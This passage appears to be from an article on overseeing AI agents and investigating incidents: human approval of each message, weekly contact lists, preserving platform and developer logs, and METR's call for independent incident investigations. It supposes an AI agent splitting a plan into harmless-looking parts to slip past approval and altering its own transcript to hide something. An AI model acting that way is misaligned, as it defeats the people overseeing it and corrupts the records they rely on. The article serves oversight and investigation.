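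Companies that use AI agents also need to know whom their agents are contacting. According to Mint, Meta's consumer agent, Muse, has to consult a person before it buys something or sends a message. Someone who approves each message separately would catch a strange request but could still miss a plan divided into harmless parts. A weekly list of everyone the agent had contacted or paid would show more of such a plan.

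Investigators should treat a hired person as a possible witness before they assume he is an accomplice. He may have kept the messages and be willing to hand them over. Police would also need to quickly get records from the platform and the payment firm, and the developer's logs where they exist. Krook cites The New York Times' lawsuit against Microsoft as a precedent for court orders to preserve AI chat logs, though that was a civil case. Comparing these records with the messages would make it harder for an AI system to hide something by altering its own transcript.

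Developers control some of the most useful evidence and may not want to publish it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Ideally, independent researchers would do the investigating. If the trail led from a worker's phone to an AI system, they could check whether a person had given the system the task.
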